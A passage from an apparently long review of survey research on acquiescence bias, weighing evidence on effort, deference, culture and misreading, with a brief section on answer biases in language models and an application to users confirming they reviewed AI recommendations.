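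In *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965), Leonard Rorer reviewed the evidence for such habits and concluded that it did not show they had much influence on questionnaire scores. Researchers had often inferred acquiescence from inconsistent answers to original and reversed statements, but Rorer objected that many of the reversals were not real opposites. He also pointed out that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with one another, as they should if they all measured the same habit. He therefore rejected the claim that acquiescence distorted scores on the F-scale, the measure of authoritarianism. Krosnick later reported average correlations between such measures of .16 to .37, which suggest that a general habit exists but explains only a minor part of how people answer any one set of questions.

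Other researchers had interpreted the two main dimensions in MMPI scores as acquiescence and social desirability. Jack Block tested this interpretation in *The Challenge of Response Sets* (1965) by balancing the scales, so that each had as many items scored for "true" as for "false". This should have removed any dimension that consisted of acquiescence, but both remained. They also matched how observers described the same people, which a habit of ticking "true" could not easily explain.

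This is good evidence that acquiescence does not cause the main differences between people's MMPI scores. It is weaker evidence about opinion polls, because acquiescence can distort percentages without changing how respondents rank. Many MMPI statements also concern the respondent's own health, habits and feelings, so she usually knows the answer. She is more likely to be unsure when a survey asks about the causes of crime.

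### When agreeing twice makes sense

Rorer's complaint about false opposites is easy to illustrate. Imagine 100 people who each go out on ten evenings a month, and who either enjoy or dread each one. They take "often" to mean at least three evenings in ten and "nearly always" to mean at least eight. Nobody acquiesces:

| Evenings enjoyed | People | "I often enjoy" / "I often dread" going out | "I nearly always enjoy" / "I nearly always dread" going out |
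|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | Agree with the first only | Agree with the first only |
| 3 to 7 | 35 | Agree with both | Reject both |
| 0 to 2 | 25 | Agree with the second only | Agree with the second only |
| **Agree with "enjoy"** | | 75% | 40% |
| **Reject "dread"** | | 40% | 75% |
| **Gap, in points** | | **+35** | **−35** |

A researcher would report a very large acquiescence effect if the statements used "often", even though the 35 people who agreed with both had described their social lives accurately. If the statements used "nearly always" instead, the same people would seem to have a habit of disagreeing.

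A pair of statements that aren't exact opposites produces false acquiescence only if both can be true at once, which usually requires mild wording. Strong wording hides real acquiescence because people can reject both statements. For example, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the split-ballot method with the statements that doctors "usually" and "rarely" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Someone who thinks doctors do so about half the time should reject both, which would lower the measured acquiescence.

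Vague wording also gives people legitimate reasons to disagree with both a statement and its opposite. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, imagine a man who rejects "I like my wife" because he loves her. He would presumably reject "I dislike my wife" too. The sceptics therefore have to show that the imperfections in such pairs mostly favour agreement, not just that many pairs are imperfect.

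### Missing the "not"

Many reversed statements are the original with a "not" added, and people often misread these. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer cite an experiment by Eifermann (1961) on statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". People misjudged 35% of the statements with a "not" and 2% of those without it. In a 1918 study by Wembridge and Means, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer a plain question, 3.4 seconds if it contained one negative and 7.6 seconds if it contained two.

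Misreading certainly makes people contradict themselves. A supporter who misses the "not" agrees with both statements, and an opponent who misses it rejects both. If 70 people in 100 support a statement and 35% of each group miss the "not" in its reverse, then 24.5 people agree twice and 10.5 disagree twice. That produces a gap of 14 points without any acquiescence. But if support is evenly split, the two kinds of mistake cancel out:

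gap = share who miss the "not" × (share of supporters − share of opponents)

In Krosnick's averages, 52% agreed with an assertion and 42% rejected its opposite, a gap of 10 points. Even if every opposite had contained a "not" and 35% of people had missed it, the formula gives a gap of only .35 × (.52 − .48), or 1.4 points. Misreading can explain a large gap for a popular statement, but very little of the average gap. For an unpopular statement, misreading should produce a negative gap, but Hill and Roberts found a positive one for the claim that voters sometimes need to be a little violent, which only 24% endorsed.

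Other mistakes with negatives have much the same result. In Carpenter and Just's order of difficulty, opponents' task is one step harder than supporters' with both wordings. Nieto and colleagues report that inconsistent answers increased linearly along this order. If each step adds the same number of mistakes, the mistakes also cancel out when opinion is evenly split.

Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer's own telephone survey, in the Dutch town of Zaanstad in 1998, allows a direct check. About 250 people heard each version of three statements, and the two versions differed by a "not":

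| Statement | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree with the opposite | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important that many citizens vote | 82.4% | 89.5% | −7.1 |
| I would not be ashamed to admit not voting without a good reason | 45.0% | 33.2% | +11.8 |
| I would certainly admit it | 86.8% | 77.6% | +9.2 |

Misreading could plausibly explain the third gap if about 11% of people missed the "not". But the same rate should have produced a gap of about +9 points for the first statement, and the actual gap was negative. Strong opinions on the second statement were fairly evenly divided, so about 83% of people would have had to miss the "not" to produce its gap. Sampling error is large here, so a rate of around 25% is also possible. Misreading may well have contributed, but no single rate fits all three results.

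### The trouble with reversed statements

Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) argue in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* that reversing statements is almost never a good way to deal with response bias. Drawing on data from a fatigue questionnaire with ten reversed statements, they recommend wording every statement in the same direction. Other researchers have found that reversed statements correlate poorly with the rest of their scale, or even seem to measure something separate.

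*True or False*, a study of Brazilian pupils by Primi and colleagues, found that scales made only of reversed statements predicted language and mathematics test scores almost twice as well as scales made only of the original ones. We might expect the opposite if pupils had merely misunderstood the reversed statements, since their answers would then be less informative. Primi and colleagues also estimated each pupil's acquiescence from pairs of opposite statements and subtracted it from every answer. After this correction, the two sets of statements predicted test scores more equally, as they should if acquiescence had caused the difference.

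A missed "not" is unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers reversed statements with antonyms, as in "I get distracted very easily". Carelessness is harder to rule out. A careless pupil may assume that every statement describes a virtue and give himself 4 out of 5 throughout. His average would look exactly like acquiescence, and the correction would treat it as such. If careless pupils also do worse at school, their answers will favour the reversed statements just as acquiescence would.

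Nieto and colleagues illustrate how these causes can produce almost the same score. They imagine a person who should score 36 out of 40 on a balanced scale of ten statements but answers half of them wrongly. She scores 25 if she carelessly reads the reversed statements as if they were not reversed, 25 if she has trouble working out her answers to them, and 26 if she acquiesces. In their simulations, adding a statistical factor for the effects of wording made the model fit the data much better but did not make its estimates of people's true scores more accurate. A well-fitting "agreement factor" is therefore poor evidence that people were acquiescing. Nieto and colleagues also cite Kam and Meyer's warning that counts based on opposite statements may pick up carelessness as well as acquiescence.

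### Does the question format harm the data?

Researchers can avoid agree/disagree statements by asking item-specific questions, whose answer options describe the thing being measured. Instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent, they ask "How would you rate your health?" and offer options from "excellent" to "bad". If acquiescence does serious harm, item-specific questions should produce noticeably better data.

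Saris, Revilla and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews large random samples across Europe. Respondents answered three questions on a topic and then, about an hour later, answered them again. Random groups received different versions the second time. This design let the researchers divide the variation in answers into opinion, a consistent effect of the format, and random error. They calculated three figures:

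- reliability = the share of the variation that is not random error
- validity = the share of the remaining variation that reflects opinion, not format
- quality = reliability × validity

A quality of .50 means that half the variation in the answers reflects differences of opinion. These are the averages across countries:

| Topic | Countries | Quality with statements | Quality with item-specific questions |
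|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | .18 to .40 | .74 to .76 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | .58 to .64 | .76 to .82 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | .44 to .51 | .76 to .89 |
| The effects of immigration | 23 | .21 to .47 | .76 to .81 |

The third question about doctors, whether they keep the whole truth from patients, was an exception. The item-specific version had a quality of .21, compared with .48 for the version with "usually". Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know, in which case they had no opinion for any question format to measure.

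The differences are large, but acquiescence may not be the cause. Another explanation, from Saris and colleagues, is that people interpret the scale differently. One person may choose "strongly disagree" because she is far from the statement's view, and another because he is certain he doesn't hold it. If both do this consistently, the analysis will show an effect of the format even though neither has a habit of agreeing.

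In the experiment about jobs, respondents rated statements from "not at all true" to "very true", and validity was close to 1. The statements did worse there because of random error, not because of any consistent habit. In the experiment on admitting immigrants, the two versions differed in meaning. The item-specific version asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the statements said that it should allow *more*. A person who is happy with present numbers could choose "some" and still disagree with all three statements, and the analysis would count this real opinion as an effect of the format. The versions in the other immigration experiment were closer in meaning, but the statements still did much worse.

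Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much Ado About Acquiescence*, compared item-specific questions with agree/disagree questions. They used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, which had asked in both formats about political efficacy, the belief that people like oneself can understand and influence politics. The item-specific questions were generally no more reliable, and the answers to them correlated no better with other measures they should be related to (concurrent validity). This was true even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do not harm the data or item-specific questions do not fix the harm.

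The two studies can both be right, partly because they define validity differently. Saris and colleagues measured how far answers were free of format effects, whereas Lelkes and Weiss measured how well they predicted other answers. Acquiescence can improve prediction if it also affects the answers being predicted. It can also increase reliability, because a consistent habit of agreeing looks like a consistent opinion. Suppose the variation in agree/disagree answers is 50% opinion, 20% acquiescence and 30% error, and the variation in item-specific answers is 70% opinion and 30% error. Both formats have a reliability of .70, but the item-specific format measures opinion much better. *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on Facebook use in which controlling for the format effect reduced the estimated reliability of agree/disagree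 answers but not that of item-specific ones.

The respondents most likely to acquiesce may answer poorly in any format. Without a statement to agree with, someone who has no opinion may pick an option at random or choose the last one she hears. Dykema and colleagues randomly assigned 64 people to either agree/disagree or item-specific questions, and some of the item-specific questions drew more answers towards the end of the list. The agree/disagree scale was more reliable, and neither was more valid. Because the sample was so small, this result should count for much less than the European experiments.

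*Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions in Measuring Subjective Evaluations* (2022), a review of the wider literature, reports that three studies found higher validity with item-specific questions, none found it with agree/disagree questions, and six found no consistent difference. For reliability, five studies favored item-specific questions, two favored agree/disagree questions, and two found no consistent difference. The item-specific format is the safer choice, but its advantage is less dependable than the European results suggest. These counts do not measure how much people acquiesce, because a format can produce poor data for other reasons, and one that replaced acquiescence with random answers would not improve the data much.

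### How much the sceptics can explain

Random assignment does not rule out faulty opposites, so a better test is a pair of statements that people cannot reasonably endorse together. Kalton and Schuman reported an experiment on crime that used such a pair. A person who blames individuals and social conditions equally should reject both statements, since she does not think either is *more* to blame. Neither statement contained a "not" that respondents could miss, yet the gap was still about 16 points.

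Hill and Roberts's results support the same conclusion, since the gaps they found were no smaller for questions with an unambiguous opposite. Reasonable interpretations of the content also cannot explain why people favour "agree" when guessing the answers to questions that nobody has asked.

The sceptics have a stronger case on the number of contradictions. In Krosnick's averages, 32% of respondents contradicted themselves, 22% by agreeing twice and 10% by disagreeing twice. Misreadings, random answers and other errors that are equally likely to produce either kind of contradiction could account for the 10% who disagreed twice and an equal number who agreed twice, which is nearly two-thirds of the contradictions. Pairs of statements that can both be true may account for some of the remaining 12 points, although strongly worded pairs in the same studies would have hidden some acquiescence.

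Careless and dishonest respondents explain some of the remaining acquiescence in online surveys. But the Bovitz panel, which had fewer of them, still showed a 4.9-point gap on political claims. Most of these claims had fairly clear opposites, so interpretations that make it reasonable to agree with both sides probably explain little of the gap.

A sceptic could accept this remainder and still deny that people agree against their own opinions. Perhaps they lean towards "agree" only when they have no answer, as the early researchers thought. Most of the Zaanstad respondents had strong views on the importance of voting, and they showed no excess agreement on that question. But Krosnick's review found that people confident of their opinions acquiesce as much as others, which is hard to reconcile with even this modest claim.

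## Evidence that separates the explanations

Most findings about acquiescence, such as its link with little schooling, fit more than one explanation. To tell the causes apart, researchers need questions on which the explanations disagree:

| | Saved effort | Deference | Cultural style | Mistakes and odd readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do able people acquiesce less, if status is equal? | Yes | No | No | They contradict themselves less, but lean towards agreement about as much |
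| Does a questioner of higher status get more agreement? | No | Yes | Only in cultures that respect rank | No |
| Do groups with equal schooling and ability still differ? | No | Only if their questioners differ in status | Yes | Only if they understand the statements differently |

### Does agreement fall as ability rises?

If people acquiesce because careful answering is hard, those who find it hardest should acquiesce most, whoever is asking. If they acquiesce out of deference, acquiescence should be linked to ability only because able people tend to have higher status. The sceptics expect people of low ability to contradict themselves more but not to lean towards agreement, because mistakes such as missing a "not" roughly cancel out when opinion is evenly divided.

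Most researchers use education in place of ability, as Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023) point out in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*. They measured ability directly and found that it had a large effect on three other shortcuts: choosing the midpoint, giving every item the same answer and answering "don't know". Agreeable people were less likely to be among the heaviest users of the first two. If acquiescence were just another shortcut, agreeable people should acquiesce less too, but *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* cites research in which they acquiesced more. (This is only a hint, because acquiescence can itself raise agreeableness scores.)

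Lechner and Rammstedt tested the link between ability and acquiescence in 2015, among 1,071 Germans aged 56 to 75. They measured ability with a timed test of matching symbols to digits, and acquiescence with a personality questionnaire of only ten statements. People who did worse on the test acquiesced more. The usual five personality traits also didn't appear in their answers until the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. That correction removes a general tendency to agree but not random mistakes, so it should have made little difference if people of low ability had merely misread more statements.

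In *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns in questionnaires?*, Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) cite this study and a 2021 study of their own that also linked low ability to acquiescence. They describe such links between ability and answer quality as consistent but modest.

Their 2024 analysis covers errors of every kind. Two samples of older Americans, 7,296 and 6,646 people, filled in a paper questionnaire and returned it by post. They had also taken a short test of memory, subtraction and counting backwards. For each of 102 questions, the researchers estimated how far each person's answer was from the one predicted by their other answers. People of lower ability made larger errors, especially on complex statements. For the most complex ones, the correlation between errors and ability was about .50 after allowing for unreliable measurement.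 No interviewer was present, so low ability can lead to poor answers even when there is nobody to defer to. But an error could go in either direction, so the result is as consistent with the sceptics' view as with the explanation that people agree to save effort.

Does acquiescence also increase with complexity? The experiment with simplified personality statements suggests that it does, especially among less educated people. Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner (2023) ran it with almost 6,000 people and reported it in *Do simpler item wording and response scales reduce acquiescence in personality inventories?*

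*The Influence of Item Characteristics on Acquiescence among Latino Survey Respondents* reports a less favourable result from a telephone survey of 400 Latinos and non-Latino whites. Long statements, long words and unfamiliar terms had no significant effect on acquiescence, while negated and ambiguous wording reduced it, most strongly among younger, white and better educated respondents. Perhaps these people were more likely to notice the negation and avoid agreeing. But statements that differ in wording usually differ in content too, so the experiment with simplified versions of the same statements is better evidence.

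Havan, Halama and colleagues (2024) found no clear link between acquiescence and ability in *Who agrees more?*, a study of 210 Slovak adults on an online panel. They measured ability with ten verbal analogies, and acquiescence with a self-esteem scale of five positive and five reversed statements. Acquiescence correlated at −.09 with ability and +.08 with education, neither statistically significant. With so few people, the margin of error is about .14 either way, so the true correlation with ability could be −.2. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and they suggest that the self-esteem statements may have been too easy for ability to matter.

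Even a firm link between acquiescence and education would not rule out deference. According to Havan and colleagues, Meisenberg and Williams found in 2008 that less educated people acquiesced more, and suggested that such people might cope with a worse situation in life by agreeing with their "brighter compatriots". That would be deference out of respect, and researchers could distinguish it from saving effort only by varying the questioner's status.

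Age is another possible test, because mental speed declines late in life. Costello and Roodenburg found that acquiescence rose with age (a correlation of .27), and Meisenberg and Williams found correlations from .01 to .22. Havan and colleagues found that it fell with age (−.26). The relationship may be curved, since the 60-country study by Lechner, Partsch and colleagues found the most acquiescence among people aged 16 to 24 and those over 55. Declining ability could explain the rise after 55 but not the high level among the young. Havan and colleagues suggest that young people have a less settled idea of who they are, which would fit the early view of acquiescence.

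The 2026 replication by Cruz and colleagues seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that ability matters. Education made no significant difference on the Bovitz panel, whereas many earlier survey experiments had found that wording affected the best educated respondents least. But the replication's estimate is imprecise. The gap fell by an estimated 0.3 points per step of education, with a standard error of 0.3. From the bottom to the top of the eight-step scale, that is a fall of about 2 points, give or take 4. Acquiescence could therefore be 6 points lower among the most educated, a large difference compared with the average gap of 4.9 points.

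People who struggle with questionnaires probably don't join online panels, so the panel may have contained few of the respondents for whom ability matters most. Education is also only a proxy for ability, so the direct tests of ability deserve more weight than the null result. Those tests mostly involved older people, though, and the Slovak study shows that the link does not appear everywhere.

A more decisive study would test ability in a random sample of the population. Everyone would answer statements and their true opposites, and a randomly chosen half would get simpler wording. If people agree to save effort, those of low ability should lean towards agreement mainly when the wording is hard. If those of low ability only make more mistakes, agreeing with both a statement and its opposite and disagreeing with both should rise by about the same amount on questions that divide opinion evenly.

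### Does agreement need a questioner of higher status?

Comparing survey modes doesn't isolate deference, because the mode also affects how hard people work. Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010) describe some of these effects in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research*. Face to face, an interviewer can see that someone is losing interest and react. On the telephone, she can only hear the person's voice, and the conversation tends to move faster because silences are awkward. People who fill in a form alone can take as long as they like, but nobody encourages them to continue.

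Studies conflict on whether acquiescence varies with interview mode. Robling and colleagues report that de Leeuw found no difference between modes, while Jordan's and Holbrook's teams found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face. Krosnick's review also reports more by telephone. That result is hard to explain by deference, but saved effort can explain it if telephone interviews are more hurried. Robling and colleagues caution that researchers who attribute mode differences to the pace of the interview have not necessarily tested pace separately from the other things that change with mode.

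Sadurska (2021) found very little acquiescence without an interviewer. In *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?*, she describes a survey of 703 paid volunteers in the United States, who rated personality statements on a scale that she scored from −3 to +3. The questionnaire contained 15 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies". The average answer to these 30 statements was 0.03. Since real opinions largely cancel out in such pairs, the average push towards agreement was only about half a percent of the length of the scale. (Sadurska also gives averages of 0.12 for the desirable statements and −0.9 for the undesirable ones. Two equal halves with those averages would give −0.39, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.)

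Sadurska suggests that anonymous respondents felt no social pressure to agree, but the Bovitz respondents also had no interviewer and still acquiesced. The topic may explain the difference better than the survey mode, because people know more about their own honesty than about rumours from an election.

Interviewers can add to acquiescence, even if it doesn't require them. In cognitive interviews, researchers test a draft questionnaire by asking people how they understood the questions. Conrad and colleagues (2025) report in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews* that when interviewers suggested an interpretation, people affirmed it more than four times as often as a comparison group did. The difference was particularly large among less educated people, which fits both saving effort and deference. It was also larger among younger people, who are unlikely to find such questions harder but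 may well defer to an older interviewer.

### The telephone study of Latino respondents

Johnson, Lee and colleagues (2016) tested deference more directly in a telephone survey of 401 people in the United States, with about 100 each who were Mexican American, Puerto Rican, Cuban American and non-Latino white. The researchers focused on people with less education and lower incomes, and 8.3% of those they tried to reach took part. Of the 33 professional interviewers, who worked in English and Spanish, 21 filled in a questionnaire about themselves. These 21 had conducted 85.5% of the interviews.

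Respondents rated 80 statements on various topics from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers measured acquiescence as the share of statements that a person rated 6 or 7. Respondents also gave their impressions of the interviewer's age, gender, education and ethnicity, and the researchers counted how many of the four matched the respondent's own. The average was 1.7. The respondent appeared to have lower status than the interviewer in 58.5% of cases, higher status in 33.2%, and the same status in 8.3%.

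If deference causes acquiescence, the 58.5% should have agreed more than the others. But Johnson and colleagues found no linear or curved relationship between social distance and agreement, and ethnicity and language did not alter this result. Older interviewers and those who valued sincerity more initially seemed to get more agreement, but these effects disappeared once the researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics.

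The respondents' own characteristics had much larger effects. The table shows differences in the share of statements that people rated 6 or 7:

| | Difference, in points | With language included |
|---|---|---|
| *Compared with less than seventh grade* | | |
| High school graduate | −7 | – |
| Some college or technical school | −12 | – |
| Four-year degree | −15 | – |
| *Compared with non-Latino white* | | |
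| Mexican American | +7 | +2 |
| Puerto Rican | +8 | +2 |
| Cuban American | +12 | +6 |
| *Compared with an interview in English* | | |
| Interview in Spanish | – | +6 |

The analysis that includes language treats education as a single number, and acquiescence falls by 4 points for each additional level. Acquiescence also rose slightly with age. Compared with Latino respondents whose cultural orientation was mainly non-Latino white, those with a mainly Latino orientation scored 6 points higher, and those strongly attached to both cultures scored 7 points higher. Adopting the majority culture therefore did not seem to reduce acquiescence in people who also kept their own.

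This is the best evidence against deference so far, because the researchers measured how respondents saw the interviewer instead of inferring status from schooling, as Lenski and Leggett's approach required. But the study could not reliably detect a small effect. Men and women, who split roughly two to one in the sample, differed by 3 points with a standard error of about 2. A comparison of respondents above and below the interviewer in status would be about as precise, so it could easily miss a 3-point difference.

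The survey also included few encounters that should produce deference. All the interviewers who described themselves were Latino, and 38% had no more than a high school education. A white, middle-class interviewer might have had a stronger effect on a poor Latino respondent. Respondents guessed the interviewer's education correctly only 22.9% of the time, and some may not have thought about it until asked. Wrong guesses would not spoil the test, because deference depends on what people believe, but a belief formed only at the end of the interview could not have affected earlier answers.

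Respondents were also not randomly assigned to feel inferior to the interviewer. A better test would play everyone the same recorded voice at the same pace, and randomly introduce the speaker as a professor or as a student on a survey course. If deference explains acquiescence, the gap between answers to opposite wordings should be larger for the professor. A variation could use a faster reading for half the sample to test whether haste matters more than rank.

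### Do cultural differences remain when schooling is equal?

The telephone survey gives a partial answer to this question too. If schooling caused the differences between ethnic groups, they should disappear when researchers compare people with the same education. They did not. Latino respondents still gave ratings of 6 or 7 to between 7 and 12 points more of the statements than white respondents did. (This measure would also count any real difference of opinion about the 80 statements, since it doesn't rely on opposites.)

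Most of that difference disappeared when the analysis included the language of the interview and the respondent's first language. This could be a cultural effect if speaking Spanish reminds people of norms such as *simpatía*. But the Spanish words for "agree" may be milder, or people who prefer Spanish may have had different schooling. Johnson and colleagues could not separate these explanations because respondents were not assigned a language at random. Researchers could do this with people who speak both languages equally well. If agreement still differed by language, schooling and personality could not explain it, though translation still could.

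Larger samples raise the same difficulty. The review *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* links acquiescence to collectivism in African, Asian and Latino cultures, but also to low income, little education and old age in the United States. Davis, Lee and colleagues later studied 1,296 Latino respondents in *Individual-Level Cultural Factors and Use of Survey Response Styles*, and still described the reasons for the difference between Latinos and non-Latino whites as unknown.

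In *Acquiescence response styles*, Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017) analysed country and individual characteristics together, using data from almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. They attributed 15% of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism. Within countries, education and conservatism explained some of the differences between people. So both culture and schooling seem to matter, although corruption may reflect poverty or weak institutions more than norms of politeness.

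Holding schooling constant is a weaker test than it appears, because people with the same number of school years can differ a great deal in how easily they answer a questionnaire. Suppose that culture has no effect at all, and that two countries differ in acquiescence only because their people differ in this skill. Suppose also that schooling differs between the countries only as far as the skill does. If *r* is the correlation between schooling and skill within each country, then:

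remaining gap = original gap × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of .5, a 10-point gap shrinks only to 7.5 points when researchers compare people with equal schooling. They might then attribute three-quarters of the gap to culture, even though culture explains none of it.

Researchers would therefore have to measure the skill itself in every country, with tasks that don't depend on language or local schooling. Javeline's experiments in Kazakhstan would be a good model for the rest of the design. If Kazakhs and Russians of equal ability still responded differently to the form of a question, a cultural explanation would be much more convincing.

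### Language models as respondents

Experiments on language models are weak evidence about why people acquiesce, even though models don't get tired and have no social standing to protect. A model that agreed with everything might only be imitating text people wrote, and a model that favours "no" may do so because of how its developers trained it. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. He compared a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", with a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no form increased answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when he asked whether they *disagreed*, so they favoured the word rather than disagreement itself. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and Tjuatja and colleagues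 had found no consistent pattern in older models in 2024. Braun's questions had correct answers, so they did not test what happens when a respondent has her own opinion.

### An experiment that varies effort and status

None of these studies randomly varied both effort and the questioner's status, so none can show whether one matters without the other. The two may also work together. *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* proposes that the respondent, the situation and the culture jointly produce acquiescence. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues similarly mention the possibility that it appears when a person inclined to agree is given a taxing questionnaire.

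An experiment could test this by assigning people at random to one of four conditions. Half would hear that the questions come from a professor, and half that they come from a student. Within each half, some people would get short, simple statements at the start of the survey, and others would get harder versions of the same statements after half an hour of other questions. Each person would see a random mixture of original and reversed statements. The explanations predict different gaps between the two wordings, as in these invented figures:

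| Explanation | Student, easy | Professor, easy | Student, hard | Professor, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Deference | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Deference, but only in tired people | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Cultural style | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If acquiescence is a cultural style, the gaps should differ between countries in all four conditions, for example 8 points in one country and 3 in another. If a culture instead teaches respect for rank, only the gaps under the professor should be larger there. The researchers would have to run the experiment in several countries, including at least two collectivist ones with good schools, because otherwise the effects of culture and schooling would again be hard to separate.

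Such an experiment would need about 630 people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps for the professor and the student, assuming opinion is evenly divided and each person answers 20 statements. Detecting that this difference is 5 points larger among tired people would take about 2,500. Both numbers are minimums because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

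The professor might also make people try harder, as Krosnick suspects a prestigious sponsor does, and this could hide an effect of deference. To check, the researchers could count other shortcuts, such as "don't know" answers and identical ratings for everything. If these became rarer with the professor but the gap stayed the same, that would suggest deference was offsetting the effect of the extra effort.

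## What the explanations predict for "I have reviewed this recommendation"

Some AI tools suggest a decision and then require the user to accept a statement such as "I have reviewed this recommendation" before continuing. This statement resembles a yes/no question, but it is about something the user has just done, largely in her head, rather than her opinion.

The closest parallel in survey research is the cognitive interview experiment mentioned earlier. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked some respondents a yes/no question about what they had been thinking a moment earlier. These respondents often said yes to thoughts they had probably never had.

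### Agreeing about one's own thoughts

The experiment was part of a pretest for a survey on Latino health in the United States. Interviewers spoke to 123 people in person, and the researchers analysed a random 67 of the recordings. In 41 of these interviews, the interviewer followed each survey question with a scripted one that named an unlikely interpretation of it. For example, after asking how important it was that people are judged by their own actions and not those of their relatives, the interviewer asked whether the respondent had thought primarily about the judgements of strangers. In the other 26 interviews, the follow-up was open. For the same survey question, the interviewer asked whom the respondent had pictured doing the judging, and could read out a list of possibilities if the respondent could not answer.

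| Answer to the follow-up | Follow-up named an interpretation | Open follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The unlikely interpretation alone | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| The unlikely interpretation and another one | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| "No", with nothing added | 41.6% | – |

People who heard the unlikely interpretation affirmed it as their only interpretation four times as often as people in the open interviews volunteered it as theirs. (The abstract gives "over five times", but seems to have swapped this ratio with the one for different interpretations, 74.1% against 13.3%.) If we include people who also gave another interpretation, the figures are 45.2% and 22.8%, only twice as often. This more cautious comparison still leaves a difference of 22 points.

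Nearly all of the difference came from people without a bachelor's degree. They affirmed the unlikely interpretation 53% of the time and volunteered it 21% of the time, compared with 31% and 26% among graduates. Conrad and colleagues think people agreeing to save effort explains this better than people agreeing to be polite. If *simpatía* were the cause, Latino respondents should have affirmed the interpretation more often than white respondents, but Cuban Americans did so less often and the other groups did so no more often. But the ethnic comparison is weak because the sample included only ten non-Latino white people, and only two of the 67 respondents had a strongly Latino orientation.

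Conrad and colleagues note that 67 interviews is a large number for a pretest, but too few for full confidence in the ethnic differences. Nobody recorded which of the seven interviewers conducted each interview, so one interviewer with an encouraging manner could have affected the results. The two groups also had different tasks, since one had to recognize a thought when somebody named it and the other had to recall it unaided, which is harder. Conrad and colleagues doubt that people had forgotten their interpretation, because the follow-up came so soon after the question. But a respondent may remember a thought and leave it out because it seems too minor to mention.

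They suggest that people might say yes even more often if the interviewer named something plausible. "I have reviewed this recommendation" is very plausible, since the user is there to review it.

### Two conditions for a false confirmation

A false confirmation requires that the user has not done what the statement says and that she accepts it anyway:

false confirmations = share of cases not reviewed × share of those cases that the user confirms

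The explanations of acquiescence have different implications for these two shares. In a survey, most of the effort goes into deciding whether a statement is true. A user who never opened a recommendation knows immediately that she has not reviewed it, so the effort she can save is the review itself. If people are saving effort, false confirmations should become more common as recommendations get longer, harder or more numerous. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI said they checked less when they were in a hurry. A tired user may also click without reading the confirmation, much as a strong satisficer picks "agree".

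Deference should make false confirmations more common when the employer or the tool has more authority. Politeness probably matters little, because the user is alone with a screen. Fear could matter a good deal, because she is usually logged in under her own name. Respect could make false confirmations more or less common. A user who trusts the tool's judgement may see no need for a review, while one who respects her employer may do the review because the employer asked for it.

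Because of this, the total number of false confirmations can be misleading. Suppose that when a software company asks for the confirmation, users leave 40% of cases unreviewed and confirm 60% of those, so 24% of all cases are false confirmations. When the head of the department asks, they leave only 20% unreviewed but confirm 95% of those, which makes 19%. The total is lower, although people who haven't done the review are much more willing to say they have. To notice this, a researcher would have to measure both the share of cases left unreviewed and the share of those that users confirm.

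If acquiescence is a cultural style or a personal disposition, some people and countries should give more false confirmations than others, and the differences should persist across tools, tasks and employers. Survey evidence suggests that a lasting disposition explains about 9% of the variation between people on a set of yes/no questions. Even an effect of that size could be hard to detect in confirmations if nearly everyone accepts them, for example 97% of users in one country and 99% in another, because acceptance rates then can't differ much.

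The sceptics would say that many confirmations that look false are true in the sense the user means, because "reviewed" can mean several things.

| Explanation | False confirmations should rise with | A change that should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| **Saved effort** | Length, difficulty and number of recommendations | Fewer or simpler recommendations |
| **Deference** | Authority of the employer or the tool | A request from an equal, or a promise that "no" has no consequences |
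| **Cultural style or disposition** | Nothing in the task; steady differences between people and countries | None of the other changes in this column |
| **Different meanings of "reviewed"** | Vagueness of the wording | A statement of exactly what the user must have done |

Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed relaxed their checks after a tool had repeatedly been right. They may have been saving effort where it seemed safe, or deferring to a tool whose judgement they had come to respect. Comparing a tool with a good record and a tool with an impressive name would help separate these explanations, because only deference predicts that the name alone should matter.

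### What "reviewed" can mean

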